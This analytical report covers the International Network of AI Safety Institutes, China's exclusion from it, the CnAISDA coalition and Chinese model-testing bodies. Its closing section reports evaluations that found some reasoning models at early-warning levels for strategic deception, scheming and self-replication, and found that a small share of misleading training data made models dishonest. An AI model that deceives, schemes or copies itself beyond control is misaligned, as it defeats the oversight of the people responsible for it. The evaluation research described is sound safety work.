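The network of safety institutes that governments had agreed to form at Seoul first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China still had no national institute, and Elmgren and Guest report that it was not invited. Some Chinese experts nevertheless joined some sessions.

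### What the members founded

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and the American institute became the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". It describes the members as technical organisations and gives them no power over companies or one another.

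The members had already run a first joint test. American, British and Singaporean experts led it, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American institute's parent agency. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it made false statements about a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A Chinese institute could have taken part in this test at little risk to the others, because the model was already public.

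Other work that week was more sensitive. TIME reported that the American and British institutes had just shared early findings from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model's biological and cyber capabilities. The US government also announced a taskforce on AI and national security at the San Francisco meeting. The taskforce, which the American institute would lead, included members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency and aimed in part to stop "adversaries" from misusing American technology. The American institute, which chaired the network, was therefore also working with security agencies that regard China as a rival.

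### Who could attend

In May 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told NPR (2024) that the United States was choosing to work with "like-minded countries that believe in democracy, that oppose civil rights abuses". When the interviewer pointed out that China was missing from the network, she replied that the United States wanted as many countries as possible to take part eventually, but was starting with like-minded ones and had "work to do with China".

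In September, when the US government announced the San Francisco meeting, she left some room for Chinese participation. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (2024), an Associated Press report, noted that China was not part of the network and quoted her saying officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She also said every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism. Elmgren and Guest took her remark about scientists as a hint that individual Chinese researchers might attend.

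NIST's fact sheet said that "scientists from non-Network governments" would join the San Francisco discussions, and DigiChina reports that Chinese experts took part in some of the meetings. It does not name them, but says they came from institutions that do work similar to that of a safety institute. The United States was evidently willing to include such experts in some discussions but not ready to admit their government to the network.

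### Kenya, Australia and the rules of entry

China had no safety institute and had not agreed to the Seoul Statement, but other countries' cases show that neither fact alone was enough to explain its absence.

| Country | Agreed to the Seoul Statement | Had an institute in November 2024 | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Member |
| Australia | Yes | No | Member |
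| Kenya | No | No | Member |
| Germany and Italy | Yes | No | Only through the EU |
| China | No | No | None |

Kenya became a founding member of the network even though it had no AI safety institute and had not agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had agreed to the statement but did not get seats of their own.

The official description of the members was also broad enough to include China. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the meeting (2024), experts would come from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". CAICT, the industry ministry's testing body, could have met that description. DigiChina concludes that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason China was left out, but Kenya and Australia were members without having one, so an institute was probably not a formal requirement.

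The network had no formal membership requirements. Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the network had no stated procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and suggested that it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as an organisation. The mission statement did not add an admission rule.

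Without a membership rule, entry depended on whom the existing partners wanted, and the United States, as host and chair, presumably had a lot of influence. In its announcement, the Commerce Department referred to coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", in similar terms to Raimondo's in May. Political trust explains the list of members better than institutional readiness does. Including Kenya also helped the network show that it was open to developing countries, although the members have not explained why they chose it.

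Kenya and Australia joined without an institute, so lacking one did not by itself exclude a country. But both had friendly governments, and Kenya does not build frontier models, nor does Washington or London see it as a rival. The members might still have required China to have an institute before considering it for membership, so having one could have made a difference.

Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested a compromise. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, while particular Chinese researchers, university centres and technical organisations could become associates or observers. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* that the two institutes could safely share testing standards, evaluation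 software and definitions of AI incidents with the whole network. She says they should generally withhold test results from unreleased models, partly because leaks could help geopolitical competitors. Limited membership might therefore have been workable, since a Chinese observer could have received the shared material without seeing those results. There is no sign that the members adopted either the tiers or a special status for Chinese participants.

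### The loss of prestige in copying a Western model

Elmgren and Guest suggest that an institute might have hurt China's image. China wants to lead in AI governance, and copying a type of body that Britain and the United States had invented would make it look like a follower. The network included Singapore and Kenya, but some people still saw it as an "Anglo invention". Japan's institute shows how visible the borrowing could be. Its official Japanese name is the English words "AI Safety Institute" written in Japanese script, and Elmgren and Guest find its logo suspiciously similar to the British one. They conclude that a Chinese institute would have to look like a distinctly Chinese contribution, and that leaders in Beijing would have to believe it raised the country's standing.

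This is a plausible reason for China to avoid a close copy, but a weaker reason for having no institute at all. Governments had already given the role to bodies as different as a regulator and a university centre, so China could have chosen its own name and design. Some well-placed people in China also seem not to have minded the association. Beijing-AISI had adopted the foreign acronym in September, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had openly argued that China should found an institute in order to join the network. But a city body and two scientists had less prestige to lose than the central government.

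### The fear of building an institute and being refused

Elmgren and Guest also point out that China could not be sure of an invitation to the network. If Chinese leaders believed that Britain or, more likely, the United States could keep them out, they had less to gain from an institute, and they risked the embarrassment of copying a Western model to join a Western-led group and then being left out.

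A small calculation shows how this would work. All the numbers are invented and stand only for relative size. Suppose that founding a national institute costs China 2 points in money, effort and lost prestige. Admission to the network is worth 10 points, and being passed over costs 6 points in embarrassment. Doing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance of admission, the expected value of building an institute is:

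10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) − 2 = 16*p* − 8

This is zero when *p* is 0.5, so building the institute is worthwhile only if the chance of admission is better than even. If the chance is 20%, China would expect to lose 4.8 points. In general, the threshold is the cost plus the embarrassment, divided by the gain plus the embarrassment.

Without the embarrassment, the threshold would be 2 divided by 10, or 20%. In this example, then, fear of a refusal changes the decision only if Chinese leaders put their chances of being admitted between 20% and 50%. Below 20%, the institute would not be worth building even if a refusal caused no embarrassment, and above 50%, the risk is worth taking.

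Kenya and Australia did not face this risk, because they joined the network before they had institutes. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, a year after the network's first meeting. When admission is certain, the gain is 8 points, using the same invented numbers. A private promise of admission from Washington could have put China in the same position, but none is known.

The two explanations differ on whether a guaranteed place in the network would persuade Chinese leaders to build an institute. It would if they mainly feared being refused. But copying a Western model would hurt China's prestige even if the network admitted it, so a guarantee would not be enough if that loss outweighed the value of membership. Nobody is known to have offered a guarantee, so there is no direct test of which concern weighed more.

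Both versions assume that China would create an institute mainly to join the network. If its testing and research alone were worth 8 points to China, the institute would be worth creating even with no chance of admission. Fear of refusal can therefore explain the absence of an institute only if Chinese leaders saw little domestic value in a new body, perhaps because existing ones already did much of this work.

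### A Chinese body with no promise of admission

Three months after the San Francisco meeting, CnAISDA, the coalition of Chinese institutions, appeared in Paris. There is no sign that any member had promised it a place in the network, and its chances of getting one were poor. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and Elmgren and Guest thought that his administration might be even less willing to work with China. DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese membership to continue, especially after new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had increased the sense of competition. The timing is some evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders were waiting for good odds of membership before they allowed any counterpart to appear.

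A less burdensome body can be worth having at a lower chance of admission to the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China loses 0.5 points by having a coalition of existing institutions and gains 6 if the coalition is admitted. If it is passed over, China loses only 1 more point, because the central government has not formally named it. The coalition is then worth having if its chance of admission is above 1.5 divided by 7, or about 21%. If it also brings 2 points from meetings with foreign institutes outside the network, it is worth having even with no chance of admission.

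Fear of refusal is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of any Chinese counterpart, since one appeared without a guarantee of acceptance. It better explains why China has not formally designated one. The Chinese government would lose little face if foreign governments ignored a loose coalition, but a snub to an official national institute would be a snub to the state. The same arrangement would suit leaders who did not care much about the network, though, and it is impossible to tell from the public evidence whether China's leaders were cautious or indifferent.

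The prestige explanation also accounts better for the form China chose than for the lack of a designated institute, because a coalition with "development" in its name does not look like a copy of the British institute. But the coalition's supporters did not avoid the comparison. DigiChina found that an official list of events at the Paris summit described the coalition as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute.

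A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest describes CnAISDA as the culmination of years of positioning by Chinese policy experts. They had probably done much of that work before the San Francisco meeting, so the launch was not necessarily a response to China's exclusion there. No Chinese official is known to have given either prestige or fear of refusal as a reason. Elmgren and Guest mention fear of refusal conditionally, "if Beijing believes" that it could be blocked, and DigiChina lists it among observers' private guesses.

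### The network since 2024

The network still has the same ten members, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). They met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became "Network Coordinator". The members had continued their joint tests, including a July 2025 exercise on how to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks.

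As of October 2026, there is no publicly known Chinese request to join the network, and no known refusal. There may have been a private approach, but the only public evidence is that China was not invited in 2024 and that the membership has not changed. China may yet become connected to the network indirectly. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposed linking the network's work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN member states established. Finlay heads a non-profit organisation, and the network's members have not announced any such plan.

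The British and American institutes, which China would have been copying, have changed more than the network has. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name days after the Paris summit, to stress risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. When the American institute became CAISI four months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it the job of looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

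The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official NIST page lists nearly the same tasks and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company that signed the safety commitments at Seoul.

These changes weaken the prestige explanation for the period after 2024. Neither of the founding institutes is still called an AI safety institute, and the network has also dropped the phrase, so a Chinese body would look less like an imitation. If looking like an imitator had been the main obstacle, designating an institute should have become easier in 2025, but China did not designate one.

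Membership has probably also become less attractive to China, because the American member now has an explicit mandate to examine rivals' systems and to secure US "dominance" of international standards. In the invented example, if the value of admission fell from 10 points to 4, the threshold for building a national institute would rise from 50% to 80%. If the Chinese government was undecided in 2024, it would have had less reason to build one a year later.

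Even Britain cannot count on access to American models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities judged them secure. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain co-founded the network and coordinates it, so a Chinese member could hardly have expected better access.

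## The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight Chinese institutions, launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China was not part of the network at the time and had little prospect of joining. Xue Lan, dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua University, chaired the meeting. He introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with foreign institutes. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account, more than 150 people registered to attend and over 140,000 watched online.

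### Eight members and a base at Tsinghua

The eight members include two universities, Tsinghua and Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are think tanks under the industry ministry, MIIT. The list was the same in July 2026.

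Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member, because it has little connection with AI and had played only a small part in international discussions. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and some of its work is for the military industry. It may have been included to provide office support, as it does for industry associations, or to represent the interests of AI development among members who care more about safety.

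MIIT has two seats in the coalition, through CAICT and CCID, while the CAC, the internet regulator, seems to have none. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, is not a member either. A body representing the whole Chinese state on AI safety would probably include the CAC, which writes most of the binding rules.

CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. In February 2025, DigiChina found that the association's website listed ten experts without describing their roles and named no director. By October, according to AI Frontiers, the site featured Zeng Yi and Wei Kai, the head and deputy head of Beijing-AISI, although their institute was not a member of CnAISDA.

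The coalition's main public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. That centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Fu announced CnAISDA at a separate event in Paris and in an op-ed for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, although the association's website did not mention her. She wrote about the safety of current applications and possible risks from future systems. Disagreeing with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, she also defended open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. This argument also suits China's industry, since many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese.

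Andrew Yao gives the association scientific standing. He was already concerned about catastrophic risks in 2024, when he warned a Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Xue Lan brings government experience as an adviser to the State Council and former chair of an advisory body to the science ministry. In 2021 that body published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues treat Fu, Yao and Xue as outside experts with strong government connections rather than officials.

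### "Association" in English, "network" in Chinese

Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have reversed the order of safety and development in the English name to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. But the organisers' English report on the Paris event has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph, so the English order may simply have been unsettled in February 2025.

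The Chinese name also describes a looser body than the English word "association", which suggests an organisation with officers and an office. It ends in *wangluo* (网络), "network", and Fu's op-ed used "network" in English too. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### The founding document

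At the launch, CnAISDA presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Singer and colleagues published the main text in both languages. It opens by noting that other countries have set up safety institutes and makes six proposals:

1. a global governance framework with the UN as "the central platform for governance consultations", in which safety institutes play "a proactive role" by holding dialogues on common risks and sharing good practice
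2. joint efforts against misuse of AI, including disinformation and use by terrorists or organised crime
3. scientific agreement on risks and red lines, early warning about systems that could be catastrophic for humanity, and more spending on safety research
4. more sharing of information on standards, rules and technology between research institutions, companies and governments
5. international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess AI risks
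6. help for developing countries with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

Under the first proposal, governments would consult one another at the UN, while the institutes would exchange information about risks and methods. The document also says that the international community should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This ambitious aim is close to the reasons Britain gave for founding its institute, but the document does not say who would be responsible for stopping the models.

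Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. The document supports this, though China would also keep using the UN channel. A preference for the UN therefore cannot have ruled out a Chinese counterpart to the institutes, but it may have made a full national institute seem less urgent.

The English and Chinese versions differ on what counts as a counterpart to CnAISDA. In the English version, countries have established "national AI safety institutes and associations". In the Chinese version, which has no word corresponding to "national", they have set up research bodies in various forms, such as safety institutes and safety *wangluo* ("networks"), the word used in CnAISDA's own name. The Chinese version thus treats a network as one normal form of safety institute.

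The document contains no promises about China's own models, and no information about who founded or funds the association or which part of the government it answers to.

### CnAISDA and the three tests of designation

The first test is whether the central government has publicly named the body as its national institute. CnAISDA's website describes it as "representing China", and Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". The organisers also claimed government support in their report on the launch, but they wrote that research institutions established the association. Support can mean anything from active sponsorship to a lack of objections.

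The Paris summit gave the government an easy opportunity to endorse CnAISDA publicly. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, one of the Party's top 24 officials, attended as Xi Jinping's special representative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises his speech without mentioning CnAISDA, and says that public endorsement from government representatives was still pending. Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, so the authorities were evidently content for people to hear about it.

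AI Frontiers reports that by October 2025 an official of the NDRC, the economic planning commission, had publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government backing. This is the best evidence for its official standing, given the NDRC's coordinating role in AI policy, but the article does not name the official or quote the statement. Even a clear confirmation would not amount to designation, because a government can back several bodies at once. No founding decree, notice or charter from the State Council or a ministry is publicly known.

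CnAISDA did worse on the second test, whether it had its own staff and money. In 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and its website existed only in English, which would be strange for a body with work to do inside China. The site was still in use in April 2026, when *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, cited it. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has gained staff or funding since 2025.

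CnAISDA comes closest to meeting the third test, authority to speak for the state. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, and Fu, Yao and Xue can raise questions with senior officials, but neither gives it the power to commit the government to anything. If it agreed to share test results with the British institute, Chinese companies and regulators would have no known duty to cooperate.

Comparing the association with three other bodies shows how it differs from them. Satariano and Mozur reported the British figures in 2026. Singer and colleagues put the British institute's initial budget at £50 million a year.

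| Body | Form | Who set it up | Staff and money | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | New unit inside a government department | The government | About 100 staff and £360 million in public funding | Yes |
| Canadian AI safety institute | Existing organisations with a shared mandate | The government | No comparable figure | Yes |
| INESIA, France | Existing organisations with a shared mandate | The government | No comparable figure | Yes |
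| CnAISDA, China | Coalition of eight existing institutions | The institutions, with claimed government support | None of its own in 2025 | No |

The Canadian and French governments each decided to have an institute, divided the work among existing organisations, and took public responsibility for the result. The Chinese association may look similar from outside, but existing organisations formed it and said that the government approved, and the government did not take public responsibility for it.

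Observers of the launch disagreed about how much it mattered. DigiChina wrote that the Chinese government appeared to have "finally put forth its equivalent of an AISI", but found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office. A Geopolitechs writer who attended several side events in Paris was much more sceptical. The writer called CnAISDA "not even a concrete organization", describing it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suspected that the government had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. Both accounts can be right, because an undecided government can still let a group of experts meet foreigners on its behalf.

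### What the Carnegie study could learn from interviews

Singer and colleagues wrote the fullest account of how CnAISDA came about, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They concluded that its main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI, including those with other safety institutes. They argue that because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government did not have to choose among domestic institutions, and the Party can still decide later who should test frontier models or oversee their developers.

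They also think the experts and the government have different motives. To them, the experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. On this view, CnAISDA gives the experts a platform and the Party a "passport to important conversations", without either having to share the other's reasons.

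Interviews with insiders are good evidence of what the experts did and wanted. The association's founders can say who took part, what forms they considered for it and what they told officials, and a researcher can check their accounts against each other. Published documents would contain little of this because the founders did much of the work quietly.

They are much weaker evidence of why the leadership agreed. An adviser knows which arguments he made to an official, but may not know which one worked or whether the decision depended on something else. Members of CnAISDA also have reason to make its backing sound strong, because foreign governments will pay more attention to a body that speaks for Beijing. Officials who opposed a national institute have less reason to talk to an American think tank.

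Singer and colleagues find the leaders' claims of government support credible, but even after dozens of interviews, the researchers could not identify which ministry had given it and suggested the NDRC only as a possibility. The same three authors wrote the October 2025 article with the NDRC official's confirmation, so it strengthens their account but does not independently verify it.

Their explanation for the coalition needs similar care, because there are at least two possible reasons the government did not choose among the rival institutions. The leadership may have wanted a coalition because it kept its options open, in which case it had a reason not to designate an institute. Or the institutions may have settled for a coalition in 2025 because none of them could win the designation, which would mean only that nobody had forced the leadership to decide.

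### Two conferences in Shanghai

Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to be an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

At the conference, CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts, on subjects including the risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify that countries keep their agreements. It also reissued a slightly expanded set of safety commitments by Chinese companies, though DeepSeek was not among the signatories. However, Premier Li Qiang announced the government's support for a different body, a world organisation for AI cooperation. AI Frontiers concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

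A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door evening session at the next World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards.

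The subjects were more technical than in Paris and closer to the work of the British and American institutes. But the presenters were from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab and spoke about their own teams' work, so the session does not show that CnAISDA had acquired any capacity of its own. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua centres, and Fu, Yao and Xue each led one.

Seventeen months after the launch, participants in the open discussion were still debating the "positioning and role of AI safety research institutions", among other topics. The organisers' report again claims that CnAISDA represents China, but describes it as an initiative of its member institutions and omits the government support mentioned in the 2025 report. The difference may only be due to brevity.

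At the same conference, two days before the CnAISDA session, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement with 28 other countries to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Xi Jinping praised it in his keynote. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations for the Asia Society, calls WAICO the conference's main institutional development. China's leaders had evidently not established CnAISDA through any comparable public act, although they could have done so at the same event.

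### Who deals with it abroad

Members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India attended the 2026 session, which CnAISDA organised. Some of them may have been academics or company staff, but science officials from foreign embassies in China also attended. CnAISDA was created for this kind of contact with foreign officials.

No agreement or joint test between CnAISDA and a foreign safety institute is publicly known. Singer and colleagues thought Britain and Singapore were its most likely partners. The British institute had already approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on "red-teaming", or deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Both examples involve individual Chinese institutions, and a foreign government that wants technical cooperation can go directly to the laboratory that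 does the work. It would need CnAISDA mainly for introductions or for a discussion with several institutions at once.

Cooperation with the United States looked unlikely from the start. American policymakers worried that technical exchanges would improve Chinese capabilities with military uses, and some in Congress had proposed restricting joint AI research. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris believed that the Biden administration had used the institutes' network to standardise AI testing within the West and shut China out. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond by building a rival system. CnAISDA was an attempt to engage with the institutes despite this mutual suspicion.

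### BAAI on the US Entity List

In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that the US government considers a danger to its security or foreign policy, usually because of alleged ties to foreign military activity. Organisations under US jurisdiction generally may not trade with listed organisations or transfer technology to them.

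The listing covers BAAI but not CnAISDA as a whole, and AI Frontiers notes that it does not forbid non-commercial contact, so an American scientist can sit on a panel with someone from BAAI. Joint testing is harder because it may involve sending evaluation software, sets of dangerous test questions or detailed results, and it is not always clear when this counts as a technology transfer. A cautious university or company would ask its lawyers first, or stay away. AI Frontiers expects this chilling effect to be the main consequence.

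BAAI's place on the Entity List also puts the American institute in an awkward position, because the Commerce Department runs both the institute and the list. CnAISDA cannot easily exclude BAAI from an exchange, because BAAI is a founding member.

The episode gives Beijing a practical reason to prefer a coalition. If BAAI had been the designated national institute, the United States would have blacklisted China's official counterpart within weeks of its launch. Instead, the seven other members could continue working. There is no evidence that Chinese leaders had considered this beforehand, but after March 2025 it would have been a sensible argument against designating any single laboratory.

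BAAI is not known to have been removed from the list since. At the 2026 conference, Alvin Wang Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. Those requests were about companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and he mentions none on BAAI's behalf.

### No designation by late October 2026

Paul Triolo, who also attended the 2026 conference, writes in the Asia Society collection that Beijing is building a distributed network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators, and that this is "not an accident". China governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in much the same way, through overlapping institutions. Triolo thinks foreigners have been asking the wrong question by looking for a Chinese safety institute. On this view, CnAISDA is one part of the system and does not need to become its centre.

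This is the clearest recent statement that China has no single institute, but the claim that this is deliberate is less well supported. The institutions could also overlap because nobody settled the competition of 2024. Triolo says the remaining task is to combine their strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation, which suggests that the present arrangement still lacks something an institute would provide.

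Since the launch, official language has focused on systems rather than institutes. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. This is possible, but the idea had other sources. The government's revised emergency plan, published two weeks after the launch, already listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, and officials must have drafted most of it before the launch.

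The system was still unfinished in September 2026, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). In October the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures on technology and industry, again calling for monitoring, warning and emergency response. *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, explains that the guidelines set a direction and leave the details to government agencies, and it mentions no new institute.

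Concordia AI, whose newsletter closely follows Chinese AI safety policy, published briefs between May and 29 October 2026 on new safety frameworks, draft AI laws, export controls and the talks with Washington. None of the headlines announces a national institute, which would have been major news for its readers. Headlines alone are weak evidence, but these are consistent with Triolo's description and with the lack of any known government announcement. China had therefore not formally designated CnAISDA or any other body by late October 2026. The agencies that carry out the October guidelines could still designate one, since somebody will have to run the monitoring and warning systems.

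## Chinese bodies that already test models and write standards

CnAISDA has no role in testing AI models, but several other Chinese organisations test them or write standards for them. If these organisations already do what a safety institute does, China may not need one. Another possible explanation is that Chinese leaders are avoiding an institute because it could slow AI development, but this is less plausible if they are tightening the rules in other ways.

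### The 2024 survey of counterparts

For *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest searched English-language studies of Chinese AI policy, the Chinese web and government sites. To qualify, a body had to perform at least one of a safety institute's three main functions and be part of the government or closely linked to it, which ruled out most university groups and companies. They found five bodies that foreign institutes could usefully approach.

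| Body | Research and evaluations | Standards | International cooperation | Best subject for foreign contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research, evaluations and cooperation |
| BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperation |
| TC260 | No | Yes | No | Standards |
| I-AIIG | No | No | Yes | Cooperation |

At least three Chinese bodies were therefore working on each function in 2024. But much of their *anquan* testing had little to do with the risks that led Britain to found its institute.

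CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, scored models on gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also checked their answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which suggests some concern about losing control of AI. Companies probably took part because a good score helped them sell their products. BAAI's platform, FlagEval, mostly measured how capable models were. Its safety category tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench was closer to the British tests because it tested whether models would help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

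### How the CAC's pre-release assessments work

The CAC, the internet regulator, can stop a company from releasing a model, but these five bodies and the British and American institutes cannot. Elmgren and Guest thought the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds.

Since August 2023, a company must assess any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and register it with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. The company normally runs the tests itself and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which does its own testing before passing the application to Beijing. The CAC took this procedure from a 2018 rule for online services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, so the procedure dealt with political content from the start.

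In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document that sets out what companies should test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5% of another set, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics.

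The same document encouraged developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-improvement and help with biological weapons, but set no tests for them. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard in May 2024, it left these risks out of the draft. The compulsory tests therefore did not cover the dangers that most worried the British institute.

In April 2026, the CAC and four other central departments extended the assessment requirement to AI services that imitate human companions, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said in September that testing still had gaps. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he wanted regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components,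 and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. He also called for better coordination where AI safety overlaps with data security and the protection of personal information.

### Shanghai AI Lab's tests for severe risks

The best evidence that China already does a safety institute's work is the framework for managing frontier AI risks that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the framework to 18 models, eight of them Chinese. The others included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

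The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs of them. The researchers set these lines by considering where a model would be used, who or what could cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further until its developer has reduced the risk.

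| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| AI research beyond human control | All green |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow |
| Several AI agents colluding in fraud | No zone given |

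No model crossed a red line. The result on biological and chemical weapons is the least certain, because the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and thought a firm answer would need much deeper study. They also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually fell in newer models.

AI Frontiers considered the report a significant step forward because earlier Chinese work had included little on risks such as deception or biological weapons. The laboratory's methods were close to those of the British and American institutes, and it used Inspect, the British institute's software, for some of the tests. But AI Frontiers judged China's safety work in October 2025 to be far less mature than that of the United States.

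Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's report in February 2026 with 13 newer models, again including eight Chinese ones, and added 17 more complex cyberattack scenarios. On a separate set of hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium ones quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. In another experiment, training models on data with 1–5% misleading examples was enough to make them dishonest on unrelated subjects.

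They also tested possible remedies. One training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions under manipulative arguments by up to 62%. Reminding AI agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. Safety institutes do this kind of research, although the update did not retest the models on biological and chemical risks.

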